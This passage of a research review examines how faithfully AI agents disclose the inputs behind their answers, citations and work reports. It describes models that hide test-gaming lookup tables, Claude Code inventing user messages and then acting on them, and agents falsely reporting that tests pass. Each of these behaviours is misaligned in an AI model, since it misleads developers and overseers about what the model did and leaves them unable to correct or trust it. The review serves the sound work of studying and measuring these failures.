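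The measured disclosure rate also depends on the judge model. In the Redwood Research post, two models judged the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts. The rate was much lower with Claude 3 Opus than with Claude Opus 4.8, and the Claude 3 Opus rate was close to the figure Anthropic had published. The original 39% may therefore be partly due to an older, stricter judge. The rerun also has weaknesses. An automated research system ran the experiments, DeepSeek-R1 followed incorrect hints far less than Anthropic had found, and the post puts the chance that its basic conclusions are right at about 85%.

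### Does it matter where the input came from?

Most hint experiments put the hint in the user's message, but coding agents receive most of their text from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies …* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models disclose the same text less often when it arrives as a tool result.

In their test, FACE-Eval, a model gives its view on a debatable question, such as a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also receives a cue to the user's preference, for example that the user is liberal or conservative. The cue appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and the wording is the same in either case. It is either explicit (a short summary of the preference) or implicit (raw material such as emails, Slack messages or browser history). The test set has 5,000 samples with a cue and 100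 without. The researchers ran it three times on each of 15 open-weight models, with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

In this test, a model discloses the cue only if it states in its reasoning that it intends to tailor its answer to the preference, not if it merely mentions the cue. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each chain of thought and each answer separately, seeing only the one it was judging. The researchers used a sample only if the model took no firm position on the same question without the cue. This makes it more likely that the cue influenced the answer, but each question has only two sides, so some answers would match the preference by chance.

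All 15 models disclosed more often when the cue came from the user than when it came from a tool. The difference ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, on a scale from 0 to 1. All 15 also disclosed explicit cues more often than implicit ones. Implicit cues are harder to interpret, but this explains only part of the effect. When Gema and colleagues compared cues that models had rated as equally clear, models still disclosed the explicit ones more often, by an estimated 0.13 to 0.14.

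A low disclosure rate matters less if the model rarely follows the cue. The researchers therefore calculated how often a cue shaped the answer without being disclosed. If *F* is the share of answers that follow the cue and *D* is the disclosure rate among those answers, the share with undisclosed influence is

*U* = *F* × (1 − *D*).

For example, if half of the answers follow the cue and the model discloses this in 40% of those, *U* is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. OLMo 3.1-32B had the largest difference in disclosure, but it seldom followed cues from tools, so its *U* stayed low. Even on this measure, every model had more undisclosed influence from tools than from users, by 0.03 to 0.21.

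Asking models to cite their sources did not reliably help. One system prompt told models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. With this prompt, the gap in undisclosed influence between tools and user messages narrowed on seven models, widened on four and showed no clear change on the other four. On the three Qwen 3.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B, the gap narrowed mostly because undisclosed influence from user messages rose. Undisclosed influence from tools fell only on GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models. A different prompt, which warned models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning, had small and inconsistent effects.

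System prompts can also make models less likely to disclose what influenced them. Gema and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Duzan and Cooper Stickland in which the system prompt told models to focus on the task and set aside background details. A monitoring model detected a cue's influence in 5% of cases, down from 16%, although the cue still changed the models' behaviour.

A reader who suspects an undisclosed influence may still be able to detect it from the rest of the transcript. The researchers had GPT-5.6-Luna score each transcript separately for how far the model had tailored its answer to a preference. When a random transcript that followed a cue was compared with one that didn't, the one that followed the cue had the higher score a little over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the chain of thought as well as the answer raised this figure slightly, by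 1 to 2 percentage points, when the cue came from the user, but made no clear difference when it came from a tool. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, did benefit from seeing the reasoning in both cases.

A second judge model found more disclosure in every model than the first judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, but the overall pattern was the same. The experiment doesn't explain this pattern. Training may teach models to treat tool results differently, or models may have different habits for reporting them. Also, each sample that delivered the cue through a tool had only one tool call, which the researchers wrote into the transcript.

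FACE-Eval did not test instruction files, which reach Claude Code and Codex in a user message, or source code, which reaches them through tools. If the pattern carries over, an agent will be more likely to acknowledge a rule from AGENTS.md than a convention it picked up from neighbouring modules, and more likely to acknowledge a convention written out as a rule than one it had to infer from code.

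### A lookup table that passes the tests

In programming, the undisclosed input can be the tests. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) gave models faulty programs with some visible tests and rewarded them for passing those tests. A model could earn the reward by repairing the program or by writing a lookup table, which is code that recognises each visible test input and returns the expected result, but fails on new inputs.

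During training, Gemma 3 4B eventually passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of a hidden set. It often submitted lookup tables, but after ordinary reinforcement learning it almost never showed them in its chain of thought. In one example, the model wrote repeatedly about empty lists and error handling, then submitted a table of the test cases.

Jia and colleagues describe this as information bypassing the reasoning. If *P* is the prompt, *C* the chain of thought and *A* the answer, faithful reasoning should carry information from *P* to *C* to *A*. They set three requirements:

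- **Sufficiency:** the uncertainty about the answer given the reasoning, H(*A* | *C*), is low, so a reader of the reasoning could predict the answer.
- **Completeness:** the extra information that the prompt gives about the answer once the reasoning is known, I(*P*; *A* | *C*), is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

The lookup table fails the completeness requirement because a reader could not predict it from the remarks about empty lists alone. The reader would have a much better chance after also seeing the visible tests.

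The researchers tried four changes to the training that kept the same rewards and altered only how the model learned from its attempts. The most reliable, CoT Gradient, updates the model's parameters only through the reasoning part of the text. Update Mask prevents the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the training program calculates the update. FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during that calculation. All three made the lookup table appear in the chain of thought much more often. The fourth, Gradient Mask, left it almost as rare as ordinary training did. The results were similar for the larger Gemma 3 12B.

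None of the changes stopped the models from writing lookup tables. The main measure of disclosure is fairly generous, since it counts any case where the lookup code appears in the reasoning. In one published example, the model trained with FACT wrote that the original program read the dimensions incorrectly, then introduced its lookup table as "a corrected version". A reviewer could spot the table, but the stated reason for it was wrong. When a judge model instead checked for an explicit description of the shortcut, the pattern was the same, with nearly complete disclosure under CoT Gradient.

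The benefit also carried over when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems without hints and added incorrect hints only during testing. Under ordinary training, the model became less likely to disclose the hints it followed. With CoT Gradient, it referred to them, at least implicitly, in about 90% of cases. Both versions followed the incorrect hints about equally often, so CoT Gradient made the hints' influence more visible without reducing it.

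These were small models that wrote one program at a time, and Jia and colleagues have not shown that the method works on large models in long sessions. The method also needs access to the training process, as do methods that train a model to write a separate honesty report. Developers who use Claude Code or Codex don't have that access.

### Citing a source that had no influence

A model can also make the opposite mistake and name a source it did not use. The clearest experiment on this concerns systems that answer questions from a set of documents and cite them. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement.

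Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that confirms it. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then found a document that agreed. The answer and the citation are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which happened by checking the citation. Some systems write the whole answer before searching for supporting documents, so their citations can't show where the answer came from.

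The researchers tested Command R+, a model trained to write cited answers. They first collected its answers to real search questions, each supplied with five documents. They then took a short cited phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrase gave no facts there, so the model had no good reason to cite that document for it.

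When the researchers added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. The 57% is the rate at which the model cited altered documents in the condition with the most such citations. The abstract presents it as a share of citations that may be unfaithful, but it doesn't mean that 57% of ordinary citations are false.

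The experiment suggests that the model sometimes chooses a citation by matching words. It doesn't prove that the cited documents had no influence, because Wallat and colleagues didn't remove them to see whether the answer changed. They also tested only Command R+, which is now an old model.

A coding agent could make the same mistake when a developer asks why it used `print()`. If it searches its context for mentions of `print()`, it will find the line in AGENTS.md. An explanation that cites this line will look convincing even if the agent would have written `print()` without the file.

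### Can reasoning be informative without naming the hint?

Some researchers think the hint experiments make chains of thought look worse than they are. One objection is that most hints are too easy to use. A model can copy a Stanford professor's answer without any reasoning, so it has little need to mention the professor.

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, examined harder cases in August 2025 by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) found that when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect this. The finding is compatible with Anthropic's low disclosure rates, because the two studies used different kinds of hint and measured different things. METR measured whether a monitor could infer that the model had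 used a clue, even if the model did not admit it.

This suggests that a coding agent's reasoning is more likely to show an input's influence when the input is harder to use. If an agent works out how a test script calculates scores so that it can exploit the script, its reasoning will probably show this. But an agent can follow "Use print() for progress messages" without working anything out, so that line could influence the code without appearing in the reasoning.

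In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make a different objection. They argue that a short text can't list everything that affected a decision, and that an incomplete explanation may still describe the model's reasoning accurately. When they ran the hint experiment on three small models, the usual test classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then examined those cases in other ways.

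In one test, researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer, even if it didn't mention the hint. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in 60% in one.

They also asked each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains of thought mentioned the hint. If *n* attempts follow the hint and *c* of them mention it, that chance is

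1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at 16 attempts, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or black squares, extra attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor hint is really incompleteness.

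Even a model that rarely mentions the hint could reach the figure of 0.9. If it mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts, it would have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. A developer usually reads only one explanation, and such a model would most likely leave the hint out of it.

The researchers' strongest evidence comes from swapping chains of thought between questions with and without the hint. This separates two ways the hint can affect the answer. The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the researchers add the hint to the question but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is the change in that probability when they leave the hint out of the question but substitute the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it.

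Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original question and reasoning. If adding the hint to the question but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If keeping the original question but substituting the reasoning the model wrote with the hint raises it to 0.40, the indirect effect is 0.30. In the experiment, the indirect effect of the professor hint was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The hint had changed the models' reasoning, which in turn changed their answers.

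The judge model in these experiments was poor at recognising mentions of a hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the ellipsis test on cases where the words of the hint didn't appear at all, and reached the same conclusions.

Zaman and Srivastava's argument matters more to someone studying how a model reasons than to someone who wants to know which input to fix. An agent might write, "The script runs in a terminal, so printing the message is simplest," and then use `print()`. That thought could be a real step towards the edit, but the agent could have had it only because of the line in AGENTS.md. In that case, the developer would still not learn which file to correct. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is a useful measure of what models report.

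### From quiz questions to coding sessions

A hint experiment has one planted input and one answer, but in a coding session the agent may read a rule at the start, discuss it while planning, and apply it in an edit dozens of steps later without mentioning it again. A search of the reasoning just before the edit would miss the earlier discussion. If the harness had compacted the session in between, the agent might no longer have that discussion in its context.

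The experiments also examine reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but developers usually ask for an explanation after the edit. A direct question might prompt the agent to name an input it left out of its earlier reasoning, or to pick whichever source best matches the finished code. The disclosure rates for chains of thought don't show which is more common.

Results from longer tasks with tools can differ greatly from the quiz results. Gema and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Thaman in which agents could find opportunities for reward hacking in the files they explored. In episodes where the agents used an exploit, they explicitly gave a rationale for it 72% of the time, compared with under 2% in Anthropic's earlier experiment. The models, tasks and scoring differed, so neither figure reliably predicts what Claude Code or Codex would disclose in a particular repository.

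A developer could measure that directly by adapting the hint experiment. They could put a harmless convention in AGENTS.md for some runs, put it in a neighbouring module for others, and leave it out of the rest. Comparing the runs would let them estimate how often each placement changed the code, and they could then count how often the agent named the file that contained the convention.

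## Can agents tell where an instruction came from?

In January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code to preview an article he was writing and list its five worst typos. The agent found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft with the typos still in it. Dwyer had not sent that message, but when he asked about this, the agent replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

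The agent named the right instruction but attributed it to the wrong person. The words "Please deploy" came just before the deployment and probably led to it, so the reply would count as correct if it were scored only on whether it names an influential input. But it would badly mislead an incident investigator, who would hold Dwyer responsible for a decision he never made.

### Messages the user never wrote

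Dwyer's account of the session, *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), also describes a milder case. After failing to finish a search for cheap flights, the agent asked whether to rerun it for the missing routes. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and saying he would check the remaining routes himself.

In April, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) described two more cases from other users. In one, the agent wrote "Tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an expensive Nvidia processor) and then claimed the user had given the order. In the other, it asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval.

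The LessWrong forum post *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* reports similar behaviour in unattended sessions that monitored the training of other models. Between checks, the agent sometimes wrote itself a message beginning "Human:" and then obeyed it, in some cases changing how it monitored the training. This happened with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

These are individual reports, so they don't show how often the error occurs. Dwyer saw it several times in one day and then not again for months. He suggests that people may notice it only when the agent gives itself permission to do something harmful.

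### A harness error or a model error?

Dwyer at first blamed the harness, which he thought was storing some of the model's internal text as messages from the user. If so, the model received a history that wrongly showed Dwyer writing "Please deploy", and its reply reflected that history accurately. He became less sure after readers reported similar errors with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. The errors also seemed more common when a conversation was close to the context limit.

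The other explanation is that the model itself wrote the user's line. A language model learns to continue any kind of text, including the user's side of a conversation. As one commenter on the LessWrong post explains, chat models normally write only their own side because special markers show where each turn begins and ends. If the model loses track of these markers, it may write the user's next message inside its own turn. Attributing that message to the user afterwards is a separate mistake.

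Another commenter's session offers some evidence for the model explanation. Claude Code had asked whether to commit some changes. A notice arrived that a subagent had finished, and the next line was "Yes, please commit." The program displayed this line with the symbol it uses for the agent's own output, while the user's messages had a different symbol. When the user objected, the agent agreed that the user hadn't written the line and said it would disregard it. The agent's agreement is weak evidence that it could identify the author, since the user had just told it the answer.

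The best evidence would be the model's raw output and the next request the harness sent to it. A developer could capture both by intercepting the traffic, as HumanLayer did to read Claude Code's reminders. There are three main possibilities:

| Did the model output the line? | Role of the line in the next request | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | User | The model wrote the line and the harness mislabelled it |
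| Yes | Assistant | The model wrote the line and later misread its author |
| No | User | The harness or an add-on inserted the line |

A screenshot can't distinguish between these causes, because it may not show what the model received. The developer could also replay the saved request many times with the line in the assistant's role, then in the user's role, and ask each time who wrote it. If the answer changes with the role, the model can read the label, so a mislabelled message would be the more likely cause.

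### When the user's idea becomes the agent's own

Agents also make the opposite mistake, presenting a user's idea as their own. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured this. The idea was always in the user's message, so the harness could not have caused the confusion.

The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests that check each repair. A model first separated the facts in each bug report from the user's guesses about the cause. A second agent, which could see the correct repair, then replaced the guesses with a confident but wrong suggestion. The suggestions influenced all five models tested. Each solved fewer tasks with them, and the drop ranged from 7.2 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 16.5 for GPT 5.5.

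A judge model extracted the statements in which an agent presented an idea as its own ("I think…") or as the user's ("The user suggested…"), then identified which of them concerned the wrong suggestion. The researchers ran the same analysis on sessions without the suggestion, since an agent may come up with the same bad idea independently. Adding the suggestion more than doubled how often agents presented the idea as their own in both models examined.

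In one task, the user wrongly suggested changing the `stack` method in a data library. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote, "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself." In another, the user blamed the way a login form cleaned its input, and the same model later wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem."

Not every such statement misstates the source. Someone who has accepted a colleague's idea may reasonably say "I think the bug is in `stack`". The researchers also required every suggestion to begin with "I think", so agents may have copied some of the phrasing. "My gut feeling" is harder to excuse, because it implies the idea was the agent's own. A developer who reads it may believe the agent has independently confirmed their diagnosis, when the agent has only repeated it.

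### Finding the source inside the model

A model could make these mistakes because it has no internal trace of where the text came from. Researchers can check for a trace with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, presented each of 120 instructions as a system message, a user message, a retrieved document and a stored memory. Probes identified the source from the activations of four open-weight models with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the four sources) of 97.5–100%, compared with 25% for guessing.

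The probes were mainly detecting the formatting around each instruction, so their high accuracy doesn't show that the models keep track of sources well. They were almost perfect even at the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, and their accuracy fell to chance when Leong removed the role markers and other delimiters.

Leong then ran a stricter test on two of the models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. It compared instructions from a user with instructions from a retrieved document, and each source appeared in both first-person and third-person wording. Leong kept the role markers and the instruction identical and balanced quotation marks and position, so the only cue to the source was a phrase attributing the instruction to it.

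Within each type of wording, the probes still identified the source with 95–100% accuracy. The control tests, however, suggested that they were recognising particular phrases:

- The probes also perfectly separated two phrases for the same source, such as "I am instructing you" and "I hereby order".
- Probes trained on first-person wording did not work on third-person wording, or the reverse. Their accuracy was 33–54%, compared with 50% for guessing.
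- Accuracy at the first layer was 58% for Qwen and 83% for Llama, above the limit Leong had set in advance for stopping the test.

The test therefore gives no usable evidence on whether the models represent "from the user" as a general idea, separate from the words and markers that usually go with it. Leong acknowledges that the analysis program left out some planned safeguards, though the omissions did not affect the decision to stop.

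If models rely on such surface cues, they could mistake text that imitates a source for text from that source. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes on ordinary web text placed inside different role markers, so that only the markers distinguished one role from another. The probes showed that text imitating another role produced activations resembling those for that role. Even a plain statement such as "The following is user text" could have this effect. This may help explain the LessWrong cases, where the agent's own message began with "Human:", but nobody has run these probes on Claude Code sessions.

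### Why an internal marker may not reach the answer

A probe shows that information about the source is present in the activations. The model may still not use that information when it answers a question about the source. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, explain this with a simple equation. Leaving out noise, the activations for a message are

*h* = *c* + *u* if the message is in the model's own role, and *h* = *c* if it is in the user's,

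where *c* represents the content and *u* marks the message as the model's own. A later part of the model reads these activations as a weighted sum, *w* · *h*. Moving the same text from the user's role to the model's own changes this sum by *w* · *u*. If *w* · *u* is zero, that part of the model gets the same result whoever wrote the message.

Suppose the activations are only two numbers, one for content and one for the author. "Please deploy" might be (0.8, 1) when the model wrote it and (0.8, 0) when the user did. A probe that reads the second number can always identify the author. If the part of the model that answers "Who wrote this?" reads only the first number, it gets 0.8 both times and can't distinguish the two cases.

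Li and colleagues tested 25 open-weight models by placing identical text in an assistant, user or system message. They looked for activations that set the model's own message apart from both of the others, and then asked the model who had written it. The results were:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Had an internal marker and recognised its own messages | 7 |
| Had an internal marker but did not recognise them | 6 |
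| Had neither | 12 |

No model recognised its own messages without the marker, and most models either lacked the marker or did not use it to answer. Seven models succeeded, some of them very accurately. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 when the message was its own and at most 0.07 when it wasn't. The results had almost no relation to the models' GPQA scores, so a model that is good at science questions may still be poor at recognising its own messages.

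The finding that 12 models had no marker doesn't contradict Leong's results. A probe can succeed by using any difference between sources, while Li and colleagues counted a marker only if the model's own message was distinct from messages in the other two roles.

To test whether the marker caused the answers, the researchers edited it in six of the models that recognised their own messages. They replaced eight components of the activations at each layer with those from the same text in a user message. The models then answered "you" at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made them more likely to claim a user's message as their own, although this effect varied widely in size. Random edits of the same size had much less effect than removing the marker.

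The marker could also affect what a model did. In a guessing game, the writer of one message said they had chosen the secret number, and the model had to either guess or let the user guess, depending on who had written the message. Nobody asked the model who the writer was. In the versions of the game that worked reliably, editing the marker changed the model's role in the expected direction.

Leong found no such effect from adding a "source direction" to the activations of seven models. In 1,895 trials, this never stopped a model from mentioning the tool it would otherwise have used. However, in a later rerun on three of the models, adding the direction altered the text no more often than a random change did, so the intervention may have been too weak to test anything.

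The models in these experiments all have public weights, and Claude does not. A developer could still change only a message's role and ask Claude who wrote it, because that part of the test by Li and colleagues needs only the model's answers. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a related test of hosted models, gives little reason for optimism, because no frontier model could accurately report its use of outside information across the different types tested.

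### Does the source decide which instruction wins?

An agent that identifies a source correctly may still be wrong about why it followed the instruction. It might say "I followed the system prompt because it has priority", when it would have followed the same sentence anywhere else. The actual reason is normally hard to isolate, because a system prompt has its own chat role, comes first in the context and reads like a policy, and any of these could influence the agent.

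Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied these features separately. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote 1,080 scenarios with conflicting instructions, such as five rules for naming the same field, and the researchers reviewed the scenarios. Each instruction reached the model as an operator's policy, repository configuration, a user's message, a tool result or a saved note. The researchers tested 14 open-weight models, most both with and without a chain of thought, for a total of 26 configurations.

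The position of two conflicting lines strongly affected which one the models followed. When both lines were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72–95% of the replies that followed either. When the lines were in separate messages, they followed the first in only 23–63%. Xu and Wu report that Codex puts the user's personal instructions and the project's in one message, so the order of two conflicting rules there might affect which one the agent follows, although Laddha and colleagues did not test Codex.

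The researchers also compared an operator's policy in the real system message with the same labelled text in a user message. (OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a developer message instead of a system message.) In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the policy won less often in the system message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The system role itself may not be the cause, because the chat format also puts the tool definitions in the system message, so moving the policy changes its position relative to them. No configuration showed this drop in tasks about output format, which had no task tools.

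The model family also mattered. When a conflicting instruction came after the operator's policy, the Qwen 3 models followed the policy in 6–17% of the replies that followed one of the two. The two gpt-oss models did so in 63% and 76%. An explanation based on the official order of priority would therefore be a poor guide to what the Qwen 3 models do.

Replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions seldom told the user about the conflict. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of them mentioned it or expressed doubt. By contrast, Claude Code almost always mentioned the conflict in Xu and Wu's stale-file experiment. The two results are not directly comparable, because the keyword search may have missed some warnings and the tasks it covered were much shorter.

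### Changing only a source's authority

The most direct way to test whether a source matters is to change only what the model is told about the source, keeping the text and its position the same. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this in 450 tasks where a model had to choose its next action. Each task had one correct action and enough trusted information to determine it. The study added a statement that either supported the correct action or competed with it, and labelled the statement as coming from a trusted current source or an untrusted external one.

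For example, the correct action might be to exchange an item, while the competing statement is "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items." If the model exchanges the item when this statement is labeled untrusted but cancels the order when it is labeled trusted, the label has changed the action.

Across five open-weight models, changing the label changed the chosen tool or one of its settings in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. The rate for competing statements ranged from 0.8% for Qwen3-4B to 15.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Switching the label from trusted to untrusted corrected more choices (4.0%) than it made wrong (1.2%).

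These low rates don't show that the models ignored the label, because the models often had enough other information to choose correctly whichever label they saw. Measurements of the models' probabilities, made on a partly different set of models, are more sensitive. A competing statement lowered the score for the correct choice by 2.08 when it was labelled trusted and by 1.10 when it was labelled untrusted, so the untrusted label removed only about half of the statement's effect. In the tests of chosen actions, the error rate was 6.7% without the added statement, 9.5% with an untrusted competing statement and 12.2% with a trusted one.

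A model in this position might correctly say that a statement came from an untrusted source and still be influenced by it. It might also say it disregarded the statement, which would be only partly true. Liao and colleagues did not ask the models for explanations, so their results don't show how often this happens. They also stated the source in the prompt text, so the results may not apply when the harness delivers text through a real tool or memory system.

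A correct action can hide this kind of influence. In one task, the user asked for two bags on a flight, while an old saved preference said four. Qwen3-4B chose two. When the researchers removed the user's request, it chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it went back to two. "You asked for two bags" would have explained the original choice well, but it would not have warned the user about the saved preference. In a long coding session, compaction could drop the user's request and leave an outdated preference in the context.

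## How accurate are the reports agents write about their own work?

Coding agents usually end a task with a message such as "I added the progress message and all tests pass." Researchers can compare this message with the action log, where the harness records tool calls and their results as they happen. The log shows whether the agent edited the file and ran the tests, but not which inputs influenced the edit.

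Studies of real sessions mostly test claims about actions and results, which researchers can check against a log. They rarely test claims about which inputs shaped a decision, so their error rates don't measure how often agents get those claims wrong.

### Sessions from real developers

Most of this evidence comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of coding sessions. Developers install a logging tool from Entire.io that saves each session's transcript to a separate branch of their repository and links it to the code they commit. *SWE-chat* gathers these transcripts from public GitHub repositories and extracts the user's prompts, the agent's replies, any recorded reasoning, and the tool calls with their results. This list doesn't include the system prompt, so the collection is better suited to studying what agents did than to studying everything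 they received.

The first release, in April 2026, covered 205 repositories. By September the collection had grown to 707 repositories and almost 18,000 sessions, with 2 million tool calls. Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69% over the same period.

The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. If a developer abandons the agent's work without committing anything, SWE-chat does not include the log. It is therefore missing some of the least successful sessions and the reports agents wrote in them.

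### How much of the work a report mentions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,851 sessions from the first release, containing 355,942 tool calls. They treated the agent's last message in each session as its report. They also collected the plans that agents stated along the way, in prose or in a task list.

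To compare prose with tool calls, the researchers reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six action types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, organising tasks, and anything else. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the planned steps that agents had stated in prose and the individual claims in each report. It sorted the claims into actions, results and things the agent said it had not done, with no category for sources or reasons.

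An invented session shows how the measures work. An agent plans to read the import script, add a progress message and run the tests. It reads the script and two neighbouring modules, edits the script and rereads it, but never runs the tests. It then reports, "I read the import script, added the progress message and ran the tests."

| Record | Sequence of action types |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute |
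| Log | read, read, read, write, read |
| Report | read, write, execute |

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. If *L* is the set of actions in the log and *M* the set of those that match a claim, then

omission = 1 − |*M*| / |*L*|.

In the invented session, the claims match one read and the edit, so omission is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6.

Recoverability measures how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. A model reads only the report and lists the types of action it implies, here one read, one write and one execute. Two of these three are in the log (precision 2/3), and they account for two of the log's five actions (recall 2/5). The score is the F1, which combines precision and recall and is 0.5 here.

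In the real sessions, reports referred to an average of 9.4% of the actions (omission of 0.906). Recoverability averaged 0.20.

These high omission rates are weak evidence of dishonesty, because a short summary has to leave out most of a long log. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The method also matches each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions could be counted as covering at most 6.8% of them. "I updated all the modules" would count as one action even if it accurately described twenty edits.

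Reports were almost as incomplete when the work turned out well as when it didn't. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so developers can't treat an incomplete report as a sign of trouble. They also can't use a report as a list of the files the agent opened, because it omits most of the reads in a typical session.

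### Reports that drift towards the plan

Agents often depart from their plans. On average, they never carried out 27.7% of the steps they had stated. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether the report then describes the work or the plan. Their measures use the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in two sequences, with gaps allowed. For a plan *P*, a log *L* and a report *R*,

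divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|.

Divergence is the share of planned steps that do not appear in the log in the planned order. Repair is positive when the report is closer to the plan than to the log. In the invented session, the plan and the log share "read, write", so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. All three reported steps match the plan but only two match the log, so repair is 1 − 2/3, also 0.33. Both values are above zero because the agent planned and reported running the tests but did not run them.

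Among the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair was zero and 38.7% of sessions had a positive value, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. However, reports shifted towards the plan, relative to the log, as the work departed further from the plan. A rise in divergence from 0 to 1 was associated with a rise in repair of 0.77 (95% interval: 0.65 to 0.90), or 0.73 after adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences.

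Part of the rise follows from the definitions. If the log contains the whole plan in order, any steps the report shares with the plan are also in the log, so repair cannot be above zero. More generally, repair cannot exceed divergence × |*P*| / |*R*|. This ceiling rises with divergence even if agents ignore their plans when they write reports, and controlling for length doesn't remove it. Pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session would show how much of the effect remains.

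The measure is also coarse because it records only the type and order of actions. If an agent planned to edit one file, edited another, and reported the first, repair would be zero.

### How often reports contain false claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false. Simple rules matched some claims to the log, and a model judged the rest. Together they found no support for 35.3% of claims. The researchers then checked by hand 99 of the claims the model had judged, without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with the model on 56% of these claims, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model found support for 67% of the 99 claims, while the researchers found support for only 36%.

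The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the 35.3%. They consider it a lower bound because the model was too lenient. They can't calculate a corrected rate from the hand-checked sample, which was not proportional to all claims, but the sample does include some clear cases. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any of them. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but its log contained no command that would have created one.

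Yang, He and colleagues (2026) made a more careful estimate in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They randomly sampled SWE-chat sessions and chose one report from each where they could, for a total of 435 reports. One researcher compared each report's claims with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They called a claim "unfaithful" if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. The term has a different meaning when applied to a chain of thought.

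Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) had at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 had three or more. The margin of error on the 37.24% is about 4.5 percentage points either way. The researchers do not present that figure as a rate for the whole collection, because some claims could not be resolved with the evidence available and the sample over-represents well-documented sessions.

Developers also complain about false reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions for problems that a developer had objected to in the conversation. About 5,800 of the sessions came from SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory, another tool that saves transcripts. GPT-5.4 found 29,896 possible problems, then rejected nearly half of them in a second pass, leaving 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

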